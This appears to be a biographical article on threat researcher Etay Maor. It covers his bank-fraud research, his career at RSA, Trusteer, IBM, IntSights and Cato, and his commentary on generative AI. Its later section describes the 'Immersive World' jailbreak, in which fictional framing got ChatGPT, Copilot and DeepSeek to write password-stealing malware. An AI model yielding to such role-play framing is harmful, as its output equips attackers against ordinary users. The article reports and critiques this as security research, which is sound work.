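# Etay Maor: a career in cyber threat research, from RSA Security to Cato Networks

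## Bank fraud research at RSA Security, Trusteer and IBM

Etay Maor is a cybersecurity researcher and public speaker who studies how criminals attack companies and steal from their customers. He is vice president for threat intelligence at Cato Networks, which sells cloud networking and security, according to his RSA Conference speaker profile, *Etay Maor*. He previously studied online bank fraud at RSA Security and then at Trusteer, an anti-fraud company that IBM bought in 2013.

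### How criminals rob an online account

Threat intelligence means collecting and analysing information about attackers, their tools and their plans so that defenders can prepare. In his work for banks, Maor drew this information mainly from the malware on customers' computers and the online forums where criminals traded that malware.

The malware was usually a banking Trojan, a program that hides on a victim's device and steals bank logins or alters payments. Zeus, Citadel and Carberp, which recur in Maor's writing from these years, are families of banking Trojan. One of their main techniques is HTML injection. HTML is the code from which a browser draws a web page, and a Trojan can change it after it arrives from the bank and before the browser draws the page. The customer then sees the bank's real page, at its real address, with something added, such as a box asking for a card PIN. In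 other cases the customer sees nothing odd, but the page sends data to the bank that the customer never typed.

A transfer from a victim's account leaves a trail to whoever receives it, so thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen money in their bank accounts and pass it on. In a 2013 post on Security Intelligence, IBM's security blog, Maor described the usual arrangement. Fraudsters put up a website for a fake company and hire "financial managers" through it. The recruit receives payments from the company's supposed clients, keeps a commission of 2 to 10 percent and forwards the rest through a service such as Western Union. Mules often don't know the work is illegal.

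Criminals meet on underground forums to buy and sell stolen data, malware and services. A cheated buyer can't realistically go to court, so members rely on deposits and reputation. *Cybercrime 101*, Maor's slides for a 2013 talk, reproduces an advertisement from someone with access to British accounts, some holding 100,000 to 200,000 (presumably pounds). The advertiser wanted "a pro" to move the money and cash it out, and required a forum deposit and feedback from other fraudsters.

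### RSA Security

Maor described his early career in a July 2024 Infosec interview, *Why is Log4J still so successful?* After military service, he took his first formal job in October 2000 at a company that applied neural networks to security. He then did some penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weak points) and completed a computer science degree that included one course on security. He next joined RSA Security as a project manager, a role there similar to what companies now call a customer success manager. He met with clients, mostly financial institutions, and had to understand both their budgets and the attacks on them.

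Speaking about seventeen years later, Maor dated this period to "2007, roughly", which is the closest available to a start date. The RSA Conference and IBM profiles of him do not give years for the RSA job.

By 2012 Maor was running a research team. He used the title FraudAction Research Lab Manager in *Mobile Threats*, a talk that year to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an association that brings companies and researchers together against online crime. Later profiles give a more senior-sounding title. *Etay Maor*, his author page on IBM's Security Intelligence site, describes him as the former head of RSA's Cyber Threats Research Labs. Both titles may describe the same job, or he may have been promoted after the talk. The 2012 title is more reliable because Maor used it while he held the post.

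The talk was about phones. Maor revisited a list of attacks from a 2009 presentation under the heading "From theory to practice!" The list included phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords) by voice call and text message, flooding a phone until it is useless, stealing one-time passwords, and the SIM swap, in which a criminal gets the victim's number moved to another SIM card. Maor argued that phones had become worth attacking because the data people kept on them or reached through them had become far more valuable.

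Citadel was the example, labeled "SMS stealer with a punch". Many banks had begun to text customers a one-time password to confirm a login or payment, so that a stolen password alone would not be enough. A text-message stealer gets around this check by infecting the phone as well as the computer and passing the bank's texts to the thief.

The hard part is getting the malware onto the phone. After moving to Trusteer, Maor explained one method in SC Media's *Zeus-in-the-mobile variant uses security firm's name to gain victims' trust*. When a victim logged in to a bank on its target list, a Trojan on the victim's computer took the login details and then showed a prompt to install a security app, "Trusteer Mobile for Android". Victims who agreed, believing the app would protect their one-time passwords, went to Trusteer's genuine website, where injected HTML gave instructions for installing the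 fake app. The criminal could then read the bank's text messages.

Maor wrote in the same post that criminals had been pairing computer and phone malware for more than four years. The earliest cases would therefore date from around the 2009 presentation, so the gap between theory and practice may have been shorter than the heading suggested.

Another slide in the 2012 talk showed a browser request from an iPhone to the control panel of a botnet, a network of infected machines that a criminal operates remotely. The request covered records from 12 to 15 May 2011, and apparently came from someone managing stolen data on a phone.

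The talk establishes that phone malware was stealing one-time passwords by 2012, but the slides contain no figures on how often criminals carried out any of these attacks. Maor's numbers were about ordinary carelessness. He wrote that someone in the United States lost a device or had one stolen every 3.5 seconds, and that 70 percent of people did not use passwords. He cited no source for either figure.

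### The move to Trusteer

IBM lists blog posts by Maor from 9 May 2013, before it bought Trusteer, his employer at the time. Taft (2013), in *IBM Closes Trusteer Acquisition, Establishes Cyber-Security Lab*, reported that IBM announced the agreement on 15 August and the completed purchase on 3 September. The posts from May to August were therefore Trusteer's, and IBM took them over with the company. In June 2013, SecurityWeek attributed one of them to "Trusteer's Etay Maor" on the company blog.

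IBM seems to have edited the old posts too. Its copy of a June 2013 post credits a discovery to "IBM Trusteer", which did not exist until two months later. Maor must have left RSA between the 2012 talk and May 2013. His title at Trusteer was fraud prevention solutions manager.

Maor's posts describe how criminals began using banking malware against targets other than banks. In May 2013 he wrote about a Citadel variant aimed at Payza, an online payment service popular in developing countries, and in August about malware that attacked users of the gaming platform Steam. A December post covered a malware variant built to target Bitcoin and other virtual currencies. In June 2014 he wrote about Svpeng, phone malware that he considered as capable as computer malware.

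### A payment that changes hands

Maor best explained how the contest between banks and thieves worked in a post dated 24 September 2013, three weeks after IBM completed its purchase of Trusteer. His colleague Amit Klein had noticed that as organisations installed better malware detection, malware authors were dropping some of their advanced techniques and going back to ones they had abandoned years before. Maor (2013) took up this observation, beginning with three exchanges between banks and criminals, which the copy on Security Intelligence includes in full.

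At first, thieves logged in with stolen passwords from their own computers. Banks responded by recognising each customer's device and distrusting logins from any other. Thieves then used remote desktop, a standard feature for operating a computer from elsewhere, to commit the fraud through the victim's own machine. Because the bank trusted that device, it raised no alarm.

Some criminals used scripts that created a payment as soon as the victim logged in. Banks began to time how long the form took to fill in, because nobody completes a payment page in under a second. Criminals then added a "slow-fill" function, which passed the timing test by entering the characters one at a time, at intervals of a tenth of a second to two seconds.

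The last exchange concerned HTML injection itself. Criminals added fields to the bank's page to collect extra information, so banks started checking for submitted fields they had never asked for. Criminals then replaced the whole page with their own. The victim filled in the false page, and the bank received only the fields it expected.

Each reply made the fraud look more like ordinary customer activity. In the Zeus variant that Trusteer's team found that month, the customer actually carried out the activity. The variant targeted a bank in Eastern Europe whose payment form asked for the paying account, the amount, the payee's account, name and address, and a title for the transaction.

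The trick depends on the field names in a web form. Each box has a visible label and a field name that the customer does not see. When the customer submits the form, the browser sends each entry under its field name, and the bank's computer uses the names to tell which entry is which. Zeus kept the field names for the paying account and the amount but changed those for the payee and the transaction data, so that the bank's computer would no longer recognise what the customer typed there. It then added the mule's details to the page under the correct names.

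Suppose a customer wants to pay 400 euros in rent to a landlord called Anna Novak. (The figures and names are invented, as an illustration.)

| Field the bank expects | What the customer types | What the bank acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Paying account | Customer's account | Customer's account |
| Amount | 400 euros | 400 euros |
| Payee's account | Account ending 11 | Account ending 99 |
| Payee's name | Anna Novak | Peter Hale |
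| Payee's address | Novak's address | Hale's address |
| Title | October rent | Services |

The customer checks the screen, sees Novak's name and presses the button. The bank receives a complete and well-formed order to pay Hale, a money mule. Hale keeps a 5 percent commission of 20 euros and sends the remaining 380 to the thieves.

The defences in Maor's three examples would have had little to detect here, because the customer was at the usual computer, typing at a human speed, and the bank received the fields it had asked for. Maor added that the injection was fixed text with no script, which gave antivirus programs less to detect and let it work even in browsers where the user had switched scripts off.

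The method's simplicity had drawbacks, though Maor did not dwell on them. Thieves could take only what the customer had chosen to pay. They also wrote the mule's account into the malware, so a bank that identified the account could stop every payment to it until the thieves supplied a new one. Maor's post is good evidence of how the method worked, but he gave no number of victims or total for the losses. He closed by recommending two Trusteer products.

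In its 2013 overview *World of Financial Trojans*, the security company Symantec, like Trusteer, described attackers adapting to each new protection. It also judged many of the banks' custom defences ineffective against modern Trojans.

### Crime tools for sale

Much of what Maor wrote in 2013 was about people who sold others the means to commit fraud. The earliest post on IBM's list describes a member of a Russian forum who was selling a ready-made kit for recruiting money mules. It contained a website template, an administration system, spam emails to attract applicants and letters for each stage from recruitment to the transfer of money. The seller had designed the kit around a fictitious brokerage firm, and the map on the firm's site placed its headquarters on the campus of Moscow University. Maor compared the kit with other recent offers that gave buyers flexibility and scale. The trade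 press covered the story, including Finextra in *Lazy crooks offered money mule recruitment kit*.

A larger sale followed in June, when a seller called "=Sj=" asked $50,000 for the source code of the Carberp Trojan (Maor, 2013). Forum members sold working copies of Trojans such as Zeus every day, but they rarely offered the source code, the human-readable text programmers use to build and change a program. The seller claimed to be working with Carberp's author and would deal only with a trustworthy member. Others were offering the same code for much less, and Maor guessed that one of Carberp's sellers had broken an agreement and an angry buyer was taking revenge.

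Observers of the market gave different explanations. iTnews' *Carberp FIRE SALE!* found the code on offer at $5,000. Andrey Komarov of the Russian security company Group-IB told the site that Carberp's own sales and support staff had sold it against the creators' wishes. Maor told iTnews that the sale was also a way for the group to leave a project that police were watching and raise money for something new. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody in these reports had proof of either.

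The price kept falling. MalwareTech's *Carberp source code, days away from full leak* (2013) described holders of the code racing to sell it before it became free, with some asking as little as $2,000. On 27 June, Krebs on Security (2013) reported that anyone could download the whole archive, about two gigabytes, and credited Trusteer with first documenting the links. Criminals had used Carberp to take an estimated $250 million from banks.

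Maor had suggested that a buyer might develop the code into a new product, as one group had already done with Citadel. After the leak, anyone could do this. Zeus's source code had similarly leaked in May 2011 and become the basis of several rival kits, including Citadel. Citadel's developers ran their business much like a software company, with a private forum where paying customers could vote on new features and a ticket system for technical problems.

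The Carberp case also shows a weakness in intelligence from forums, much of which is advertising. Maor's post reproduced the seller's description at length, including the claim that Carberp's bootkit, which loads before the operating system, worked on every version of Windows from XP to Windows 8. When the code leaked, Peter Kruse of the Danish company CSIS examined it and found the bootkit incomplete and useless against Windows 8.

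Maor turned this material into a talk for a general audience. The *Cybercrime 101* slides, which date from late 2013, when Trusteer already called itself an IBM company, describe how easy online crime had become. Maor said that stealing passwords took a lot of work in 1991, but that by 2000 criminals had programs with buttons and menus. For 2013 he offered "5 ½ steps" to successful fraud, which included gathering intelligence, developing an answer to the bank's defences, protecting the investment and learning new tricks. Step 2.5 was for anyone too lazy to do the development, since "Someone will do it for you" for the right price. A decade later he made a similar case about AI tools.

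The talk included data from a large British bank that Maor did not name. Over three weeks, Trusteer reviewed 1.5 million accounts and 10 million login attempts. Customers made 30 percent of their online banking visits from mobile devices, and Trusteer had confirmed fraud through that channel. It had also noticed criminals who got into accounts but took no money. Maor asked on his slides why these criminals left the money and how the mobile fraud happened, but the slides did not include answers.

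Ten million login attempts on 1.5 million accounts is fewer than seven per account in three weeks, about what ordinary customers might produce by checking their balances. The totals measure how much activity Trusteer examined rather than how much fraud there was, and the slides give no count of fraudulent logins.

### Executive security advisor at IBM

Maor later became an executive security advisor at IBM. IBM's copies of the 2013 posts now give that title, but he was still using his Trusteer title when he wrote them. The new job involved more public speaking. IBM's profile describes him as leading research and awareness work on security and fraud, and lists conferences in the United States, Europe and Asia.

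The same profile mentions that Business Insider included Maor among 17 "rock star" employees of IBM in 2015. The magazine explained in *17 IBM rock star employees that show the company's new direction* that it had asked IBM to point out its rising stars. The listing is therefore evidence that IBM wanted to show Maor to the public, but not an independent judgement of the research.

Maor also trained organisations to respond to security breaches. Boston College's *Faculty Directory* says he "created and led" this training as executive security advisor at IBM. Total Retail's *Etay Maor*, a later profile, places the same work at Trusteer, "acquired by IBM". The two profiles may differ only in what they call the business after IBM absorbed it. Neither dates the training.

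It may be connected with the cyber range that IBM opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2016, a simulator in which clients practised for an attack. In the exercise described in Threatpost's *IBM Opens Attack Simulation Test Center*, participants ran a fictional Fortune 100 company for a day, on a network with no outside connection, while IBM's staff attacked it with live malware. The attack developed according to the participants' decisions, so they could see the consequences of bad ones. The staff could make it harder for experienced teams or easier for executives who had never faced an attack. IBM also wanted clients to rehearse the steps that follow the technical work, such as notifying regulators, customers and the press, according to SecurityWeek's *New IBM Cyber Range Helps Organizations Respond to Attacks*.

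Neither report of the opening mentions Maor, however, and the profiles that credit him with the training do not place it in Cambridge. He may well have taught there, but there is no documentary evidence of it.

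## IntSights, Cato Networks and university teaching

After IBM, Maor became chief security officer of IntSights, a company that sold threat intelligence. None of the published profiles gives a start date, but the trade press was quoting him under that title by November 2019. He left for Cato Networks in 2021.

Veterans of Israeli military intelligence units founded IntSights in 2015, according to Pick (2019) in *Cyber Intelligence Company IntSights Appoints New Chief Revenue Officer*. The company gathered threat intelligence into a database and gave each customer an analysis of the threats to its business. It specialised in "external" intelligence, meaning signs of danger outside the customer's network, such as employees' passwords for sale on a forum.

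Much of Maor's work as chief security officer was with customers, although the role normally involves protecting the employer's own systems. According to his speaker profile at SecureWorld, which runs security conferences, he led the company's advisory practice and helped other companies' security chiefs build their programmes around an assessment of risk.

### Research on criminal markets

Maor's earliest dated work for IntSights is *Kilos* (2019), a post now on Rapid7's site. It reviews a search engine for illegal goods on the dark web, the sites that people reach through software such as Tor, which hides their identity and location. The developer announced Kilos on Reddit on 15 November 2019, and Maor reviewed it that month. Buyers could search many markets and forums at once and filter the results by price, currency or the country a seller shipped from. Drugs dominated the list of popular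 searches, but "passport" and "bank drop" also appeared, and Maor took both as signs of fraud. SecurityWeek's *Meet Kilos, a New Search Engine for the Dark Web* explained "bank drop" as card details, though fraudsters more often use the term for an account that receives stolen money, such as a money mule's.

Maor also opened accounts on some of the lesser markets with a false email address, and immediately got a warning that someone had tried to get into the email account. He told SecurityWeek that the markets' administrators were evidently trying their customers' passwords elsewhere.

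Some criminals were leaving the markets to deal directly with buyers over services such as Telegram. Maor did not expect most to follow, because strangers dealing directly would lack the markets' seller reviews and escrow, which held the money and the goods until both sides had delivered. Kilos's operator claimed that it had answered 15,437 searches since 10 November, which would be about 900 a day or more.

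In April 2020, as the pandemic gave criminals new accounts to steal, IntSights researchers found a criminal sharing more than 2,300 usernames and passwords for the video-meeting service Zoom, according to Security Magazine's *Zoom Database of Credentials up for Sale on Dark Web Forums* (2020). Many belonged to banks, hospitals and other organisations, and some entries included the host key, a code for taking control of a meeting. Forum members discussed "credential stuffing", in which an attacker tries passwords leaked from one service on another. This works on anyone who reuses a password, even if nobody has broken into Zoom. The report does not establish how the criminal got these logins.

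In June Maor wrote about stolen YouTube accounts. Criminals could use a popular channel to spread malware or defraud its viewers, or make the owner pay to get it back. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Demand Surges for YouTube Accounts* described one auction of more than 680 accounts with a starting price of $400, less than 60 cents each. Some auctions lasted only 24 hours, because the owner might soon persuade YouTube to return the account. The evidence that demand was growing was thin. It came from what IntSights had seen for sale over a few weeks and from a quick poll on one forum, where 80 percent wanted more YouTube logins on offer, though members would probably want more of most stolen goods.

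The surviving copy, Rapid7's *Leaked YouTube Credentials Growing in Popularity on Dark Web Forums* (2020), credits the discovery to "Rapid7 researchers", but Rapid7, a Boston security company, did not own IntSights at the time. Rapid7 seems to have added its own name to the older work after buying IntSights, as IBM seems to have done with the Trusteer posts.

Rapid7 (2021) announced on 19 July 2021 that it was buying IntSights for about $335 million in cash and stock. Maor joined Cato the same year, but no source gives the month, so it is unclear whether he left IntSights before or after the sale.

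### Cato Networks and Maor's titles

A company with several offices has traditionally bought its network links, firewalls and remote-access software separately. Cato replaces these with a single cloud service, a combination the industry calls secure access service edge, or SASE. Traffic between a customer's offices, remote workers and cloud programs passes through Cato's global network, which checks it for threats.

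Shlomo Kramer and Gur Shatz founded Cato Networks in 2015, according to Contrary Research's *Cato Networks*. By July 2026 it had more than 4,800 customers and over $415 million in annual recurring revenue, up 42 percent from a year earlier, according to Globes' *Cato Networks annual recurring revenue exceeds $415m* (2026). It was still privately held that September, when employees and early investors sold $100 million of their shares, as reported in Globes' *Cato Networks completes $100m secondary offering* (2026).

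Maor has had three titles at Cato. He was first senior director of security strategy, according to his biography beside a 30 November 2023 article on DevOps.com's *Latest from Etay*. By 25 April 2024 he was chief security strategist, according to a press release from Cato Networks (2024). He was still using that title a year later in an interview at the RSA Conference, NYSE's *Cato Networks Chief Security Strategist Etay Maor at RSAC 2025*. In a release of 18 March 2026, Cato Networks (2026) called him vice president of threat intelligence.

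Press releases are better evidence for these dates than author biographies, which websites update at different times or not at all. The biography on a post that Maor published the same day as the April 2024 release now lists him as vice president, while Boston College still lists him as senior director. All three titles appear on Cato's *Cybersecurity Master Class* page, with chief security strategist in the header and vice president in the newest episode.

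### Cato CTRL

That post of 25 April 2024, *Cato CTRL* (Maor, 2024), announced Cato's Cyber Threats Research Lab, or Cato CTRL. In it, Maor recalled problems he had faced at "a TI company", which must be IntSights. Intelligence came from scattered sources, there was too much of it, and analysts had to sort through false alarms to find anything they could use. When Rapid7 bought IntSights, one of its executives had similarly complained that much threat intelligence lacked context and created extra work. Cato and Rapid7 both proposed to combine intelligence about attackers with data from inside customers' networks.

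Cato already had the inside data, because it stores metadata on every traffic flow that crosses its network, roughly a record of which device connected to what. The group adds hundreds of security feeds (lists of known threats from other sources) and what Cato calls "human intelligence operations". Maor's posts show part of these operations, quoting discussions on Russian forums and an advertisement from a closed Telegram channel.

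The combination helped in 2023, before the group had its name, after attackers planted malware in software from 3CX, which makes internet phone systems. A customer with a list of the attackers' servers would have known what to look for, but Cato could search its traffic records for machines already communicating with one of them. It told the affected customers which of their devices the attackers had compromised and blocked the servers' addresses for everyone else.

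Maor said the group had nearly 50 data scientists and threat researchers working on security alone in April 2024. Cato says the members include former military intelligence analysts and academics. The 2026 release names Vitaly Simonovich and Tomer Agayev, both security researchers, and Tal Darsan, a director of the service that monitors customers' networks for attacks. At least some members therefore have other jobs in the company.

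Cato usually calls Maor a "founding member" in its publicity but does not define the term. The company was publishing threat reports before it adopted the new name, and Maor called the first report under that name "revamped" in Cato Networks' *Cato CTRL Issues New SASE Threat Report*. He seems to have helped bring existing work together under one name, and he then became its main spokesman. He also wrote in the launch post that he was leading Cato's threat intelligence efforts.

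According to Cato Networks' *Cato CTRL*, the group writes for the staff who handle alerts, their managers, and company boards. Its first quarterly report covered January to March 2024 and drew on 1.26 trillion network flows from more than 2,200 customers. The main security finding was that attackers still relied on old weaknesses. A seven-year-old flaw in PHPUnit, a software testing tool, accounted for 33 percent of the attempts from outside to exploit known flaws, according to Cato Networks' *Cyber Threat Research* (2024).

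In the same report, Cato warned that companies trusted their internal networks too much. It wrote that 54 percent of "all traffic" was telnet, an old unencrypted way to control a computer remotely, and that 46 percent was outdated versions of SMB, a system for sharing files. Those figures add up to 100 percent, which would leave no web traffic, yet Cato also reported that 62 percent of web traffic was unencrypted. The first two percentages are probably shares of narrower categories, such as SMB traffic alone.

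In a second report, published that August, Cato Networks (2024) found 61 percent more inbound attempts to exploit the Log4j flaw in widely used logging software than in the previous quarter. Total flows had grown only about 10 percent, so the larger amount of data does not explain the rise. The report counts attempts rather than successful attacks, and only among Cato's own customers.

### What Maor writes and what colleagues research

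Maor often explains other people's research. In his post on the 3CX attack, he described how the attack worked and how Cato responded, then referred readers to another company, Cyble, for detailed technical analysis. Elsewhere he credited Simonovich with a study of how to attack customised chatbots. The forum posts are closer to his work at Trusteer and IntSights, since in them he quotes criminals' conversations and judges how seriously to take them.

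Much of Cato CTRL's technical research is published under names other than Maor's. On 3 November 2026 Cato published an investigation of phishing emails that impersonated the Israel Tax Authority and abused SimpleHelp, a remote technical support program. Waizel, Tarab and colleagues (2026), in *Cato CTRL Research on Suspected Iranian MuddyWater Activity*, tentatively linked the campaign to MuddyWater, an Iranian hacking group. Maor is not among the five named authors, all of whom are his colleagues. A discovery by Cato CTRL is therefore not necessarily his, even when he is the person quoted about it.

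He also writes advice columns for SC Media, most recently on 8 September 2026. A February 2026 column recommended SASE for inspecting encrypted traffic. Cato sells SASE, so the column can be read partly as advocacy for his employer's kind of product.

### Teaching and public education

Maor has a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in counterterrorism and cyber-terrorism from IDC Herzliya, an Israeli university now called Reichman University. The profiles do not include dates for either degree.

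He is an adjunct professor at Boston College, in the law school's Master of Legal Studies programme in cybersecurity, risk and governance. Tuition for 2026–27 is $2,236 per credit, according to Boston College's *Master of Legal Studies in Cybersecurity, Risk and Governance*. No public source names his course or the year he began, but he was teaching at the college while at IntSights, so he must have started by 2021.

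In publicity for the Boston College programme, Maor told prospective students that active practitioners would teach them tools based on "real cyberattacks that are happening now". Many of his students are not technical, and he said on the podcast Future of Cybercrime that these students sometimes devised more creative attack scenarios than people with a conventional technical outlook. That is plausible for crimes like those he studied at Trusteer, in which thieves had to persuade customers to install a fake security app, though it is only his impression as a teacher.

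RSA Conference also lists Maor as a guest lecturer at MIT but gives no dates or department. According to his Infosecurity Magazine profile, he has served on the committees that review proposed talks for two security conferences, RSA Conference and QuBit.

Maor teaches a wider audience mostly through Cato's Cybersecurity Masterclass, an online series that had reached 24 episodes by late 2026. He usually hosts. Some sessions are demonstrations, including one on using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to find gaps in a company's defences. In others he interviews a guest about their work. Moti Cristal, whose 25 years as a negotiator included hostage cases, discussed bargaining with ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment. Other episodes covered the FBI's view of ransomware and featured an adviser from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency,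 and the security chief of Delta Airlines.

In episode 15, Maor interviewed Hector Monsegur, who belonged to the hacking group LulzSec as "Sabu" and later became a security professional. The series is also marketing for Cato, and several recent episodes are about AI, a field in which the company sells products. But the outside guests share experience that Cato's own staff could not.

### How criminals expose themselves

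The RSA Conference programme for 23 March 2026 listed "The Anatomy of Criminal Failure", a talk by Maor and Simonovich about police operations against criminal groups between 2023 and 2025. Its argument, according to Cato Networks' summary, was that these groups collapsed because of repeated failures of operational security (OPSEC) rather than "elite law enforcement tactics". OPSEC is the practice of hiding who you are and how you work.

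The summary lists ego, traceable cryptocurrency, reused infrastructure and slips that reveal a person's identity. Most of these mistakes connect two things the criminal meant to keep apart. Many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so an investigator can follow the coins to an exchange that knows its customer's name. If a gang uses the same server for two operations, an investigator can link them. Maor had encountered the same weakness as a target in 2019, when the operators of criminal markets tried his password on his email account.

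The cases were the ransomware group ALPHV, the malware network Qakbot, and the stolen-data seller IntelBroker. Cato CTRL had written about IntelBroker in its August 2024 report, when the seller was moderating BreachForums and offering data from companies such as AMD and T-Mobile.

The summary separates criminals' mistakes too sharply from good police work. An investigator still has to trace a traceable payment before it exposes anyone, and that can take considerable skill. The choice of cases also weakens the argument, because groups that the police have already broken up can't show whether criminals still at large make fewer mistakes or have just been luckier.

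## The turn to generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Maor began speaking regularly about generative AI in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes prose and computer code on request. At first Maor mostly discussed how criminals could use such systems. As companies connected LLMs to their email, files and databases, he turned to how criminals could attack the LLMs themselves.

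The episodes of Cato's Cybersecurity Masterclass reflect this change. Cato Networks lists them in order but without dates, so the dates below are estimates based on the episode descriptions and Maor's job titles.

| Episode | Subject | Likely date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Disinformation and deepfakes | 2021 or 2022 | Six episodes before a review of 2022's worst breaches |
| 11 | ChatGPT in attack and defence | Early 2023 | ChatGPT had been in the news for "the last couple of months" |
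| 13 | AI security | Mid-2023 | Maor announced it in a post comparing ChatGPT with Google's new chatbot, Bard |
| 19 | Misuse and abuse of AI | April 2024 to early 2025 | Uses the name Cato CTRL, and comes before an outlook for 2025 |
| 22 | Attacks on AI agents | 2025 or 2026 | Follows the 2025 outlook |
| 23 | AI browsers | 2025 or 2026 | Follows episode 22 |
| 24 | Why AI agents fail | 2026 | Calls Maor vice president |

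Maor was covering deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or audio of a person) before ChatGPT's release. Episode 11, *Offensive And Defensive AI*, was a panel with Sam Curry of Cybereason and Ofer Maor of Mitiga, both security companies. It covered the stages of a break-in at which ChatGPT might help an attacker, from writing phishing emails to getting stolen data out, and ChatGPT's uses for defenders, such as debugging code and predicting an attacker's next step.

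Maor also wrote about ChatGPT and cybersecurity for CU Times, a trade publication for credit unions. His author page there lists that article and two earlier ones on the Zeus Trojan, from his time at Trusteer.

### What criminals made of the chatbots

In mid-2023 Maor published a conversation from a Russian underground forum in which members compared ChatGPT with Bard. They had common complaints, such as that both chatbots made up answers and that ChatGPT refused some requests on legal grounds. One member thought Bard wrote better code, while another found both "very limited" for writing code from scratch. A third expected the technology to be ready in about five years.

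Maor later said the members in the thread had concluded that LLMs were years away from practical use in attacks. His summary goes further than the posts he quoted, in which members discussed code, web searches and everyday use but did not mention attacks.

Maor had better evidence about WormGPT, which the press had described as a malicious AI tool for criminals. Buyers found that it was a ChatGPT bot with the same restrictions and made-up answers. A known Russian criminal then used a closed Telegram channel to seek AI experts to develop a product called xGPT. Maor took xGPT more seriously because the criminal had already sold access to American government bodies and banks. Maor suggested that the criminal might build it from OpenAI's customised versions of ChatGPT, with rules that ignored OpenAI's restrictions. But a customised ChatGPT still depends on OpenAI's model, so an xGPT built this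 way could easily have disappointed buyers as WormGPT did.

Maor remained sceptical for a while. In episode 13, *Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Security*, he and Diana Kelley, security chief of Protect AI, offered five questions to put to any vendor that claims to use AI. Qwoted (2024), a site that connects reporters with experts, listed a talk by Maor in London on 6 March 2024 on whether AI was overhyped.

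Cato CTRL's first quarterly report, covering the start of 2024, described criminals making modest use of LLMs to improve existing tools such as SQLMap, a program that finds and exploits weaknesses in websites' databases. The group also saw advertisements for fake credentials and deepfakes. The report's summary doesn't include counts of these activities. The criminals improving SQLMap presumably already knew how to use it, but a year later Cato was warning about people with no technical skill.

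### ProKYC and accounts for people who do not exist

In October 2024 Maor returned to a subject close to bank fraud. Maor (2024), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, described ProKYC, a deepfake tool on sale to criminals who want to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges under invented identities. KYC stands for "know your customer", the checks a financial company makes on its customers' identities.

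Some exchanges ask new customers for a government-issued document and then check their faces by webcam. ProKYC forges a passport for an invented person and makes a video of that person turning their head from side to side. A demonstration for potential buyers showed the exchange Bybit verifying an account for a fictitious Australian within minutes.

Maor presented this as a way to beat two-factor authentication, with the passport as something the customer has and the face as something the customer is. The comparison is a little misleading because an exchange opening a new account has no face on file, whereas a bank can have one to check when an existing customer logs in. The exchange compares the face with the passport instead, and here the same tool made both. Checking the passport against government records would be a stronger defence, though Maor did not discuss it.

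Maor listed mule accounts among the uses of such a tool. The fraudsters he wrote about in 2013 had to recruit money mules and trust them to pass the money on. A criminal who can open an account for a nonexistent person doesn't have to recruit a mule, so the police have none to question.

Most of the evidence that ProKYC worked comes from its demonstration, which is an advertisement, like the 2013 description of the Carberp source code. Maor reported that criminals had reviewed the tool favourably but gave no number of buyers or accounts. He also cited more than $5.3 billion in losses from new-account fraud in 2023, up from $3.9 billion in 2022. Those figures cover every method of opening a fraudulent account, most of which need no deepfake.

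Maor acknowledged that exchanges can't simply make their checks stricter, because they would then reject honest customers with slow connections. He recommended that a person review suspicious cases, looking for unnaturally high picture quality or odd movements of the eyes and lips.

### The Immersive World test

In March 2025 Cato announced that it had used a jailbreak to get AI models to write infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and similar data from a device. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse. According to Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025), a Cato researcher who had never written malware used a fictional story to get ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek to write infostealers for Google's Chrome browser. Cato called the technique "Immersive World".

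TechRadar's *Not even fairy tales are safe* identified the models as ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Copilot. Cato ran the test in a controlled environment, and the malware worked against Chrome 133, according to SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI*. The researcher gave the models no information about how to extract or decrypt the passwords, which is important for Cato's case because the models supplied that part of the expertise.

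Cato did not name the researcher in its announcement. Vitaly Simonovich, who spoke for the work, is a threat intelligence researcher, which matches the description of the unnamed person but isn't enough to identify him as the researcher. Maor's documented contribution was a comment as Cato's chief security strategist that the technique "should have been blocked by GenAI guardrails. It wasn't."

Cato reported the result to DeepSeek, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, which makes Chrome. DeepSeek did not reply. The other three confirmed that they had received the report, but Google declined to look at the malicious code, according to SecurityWeek.

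Cato used the test to announce the rise of the "zero-knowledge threat actor", its name for an attacker who does not know how to write malware and relies on AI tools. It called this "a fundamental shift in the threat landscape" and said anyone could now attack companies with off-the-shelf tools.

The test shows only that one person got working malware out of models whose makers had tried to prevent it. The AI companies had good reason to fix the problem, but a single success can't show how many novices would manage the same thing, or how much the AI helped. To measure both, Cato would have needed to give the task to a group of novices with AI and a similar group without it, and compare how many in each succeeded and how long they took.

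The researcher was also an unusual novice, because someone who studies attackers for a living probably knows better than most people what an infostealer should do and how to tell whether it works. Cato acknowledged some human help in a passage that SecurityWeek quoted: "We offered suggestions, feedback, and guidance."

Cato Networks' *2025 Cato CTRL Threat Report* said that cybercrime "isn't limited to skilled threat actors anymore". Maor had made the same point about crime tools for sale in 2013, before generative AI tools were available to novices. AI may make malware cheaper or easier to get than it was on the forums, but the test did not compare the two. It also did not cover the rest of the crime, in which a thief has to get the infostealer onto victims' computers, avoid detection and turn the stolen passwords into money.

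The report drew on 1.46 trillion network flows from more than 3,000 customers, but the jailbreak was a separate laboratory test, and the announcement does not link any of that traffic to malware that novices had made with AI.

By 2026 there was a stronger reason to worry about AI-assisted attacks than the help AI could give novices. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) explained that models could already find serious software flaws that human reviewers had missed for years, and that the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack was shrinking from months to hours. Maor and Cato's chief executive, Shlomo Kramer, discussed the same concern in the Cato Networks webinar *Defending Against the Next Generation of Agentic Attacks*. Its description names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that could reduce the time and skill an attack requires. Faster discovery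 of flaws helps expert attackers at least as much as beginners, and it makes the forum member's five-year forecast look too slow.

### Attacks on AI agents and browsers

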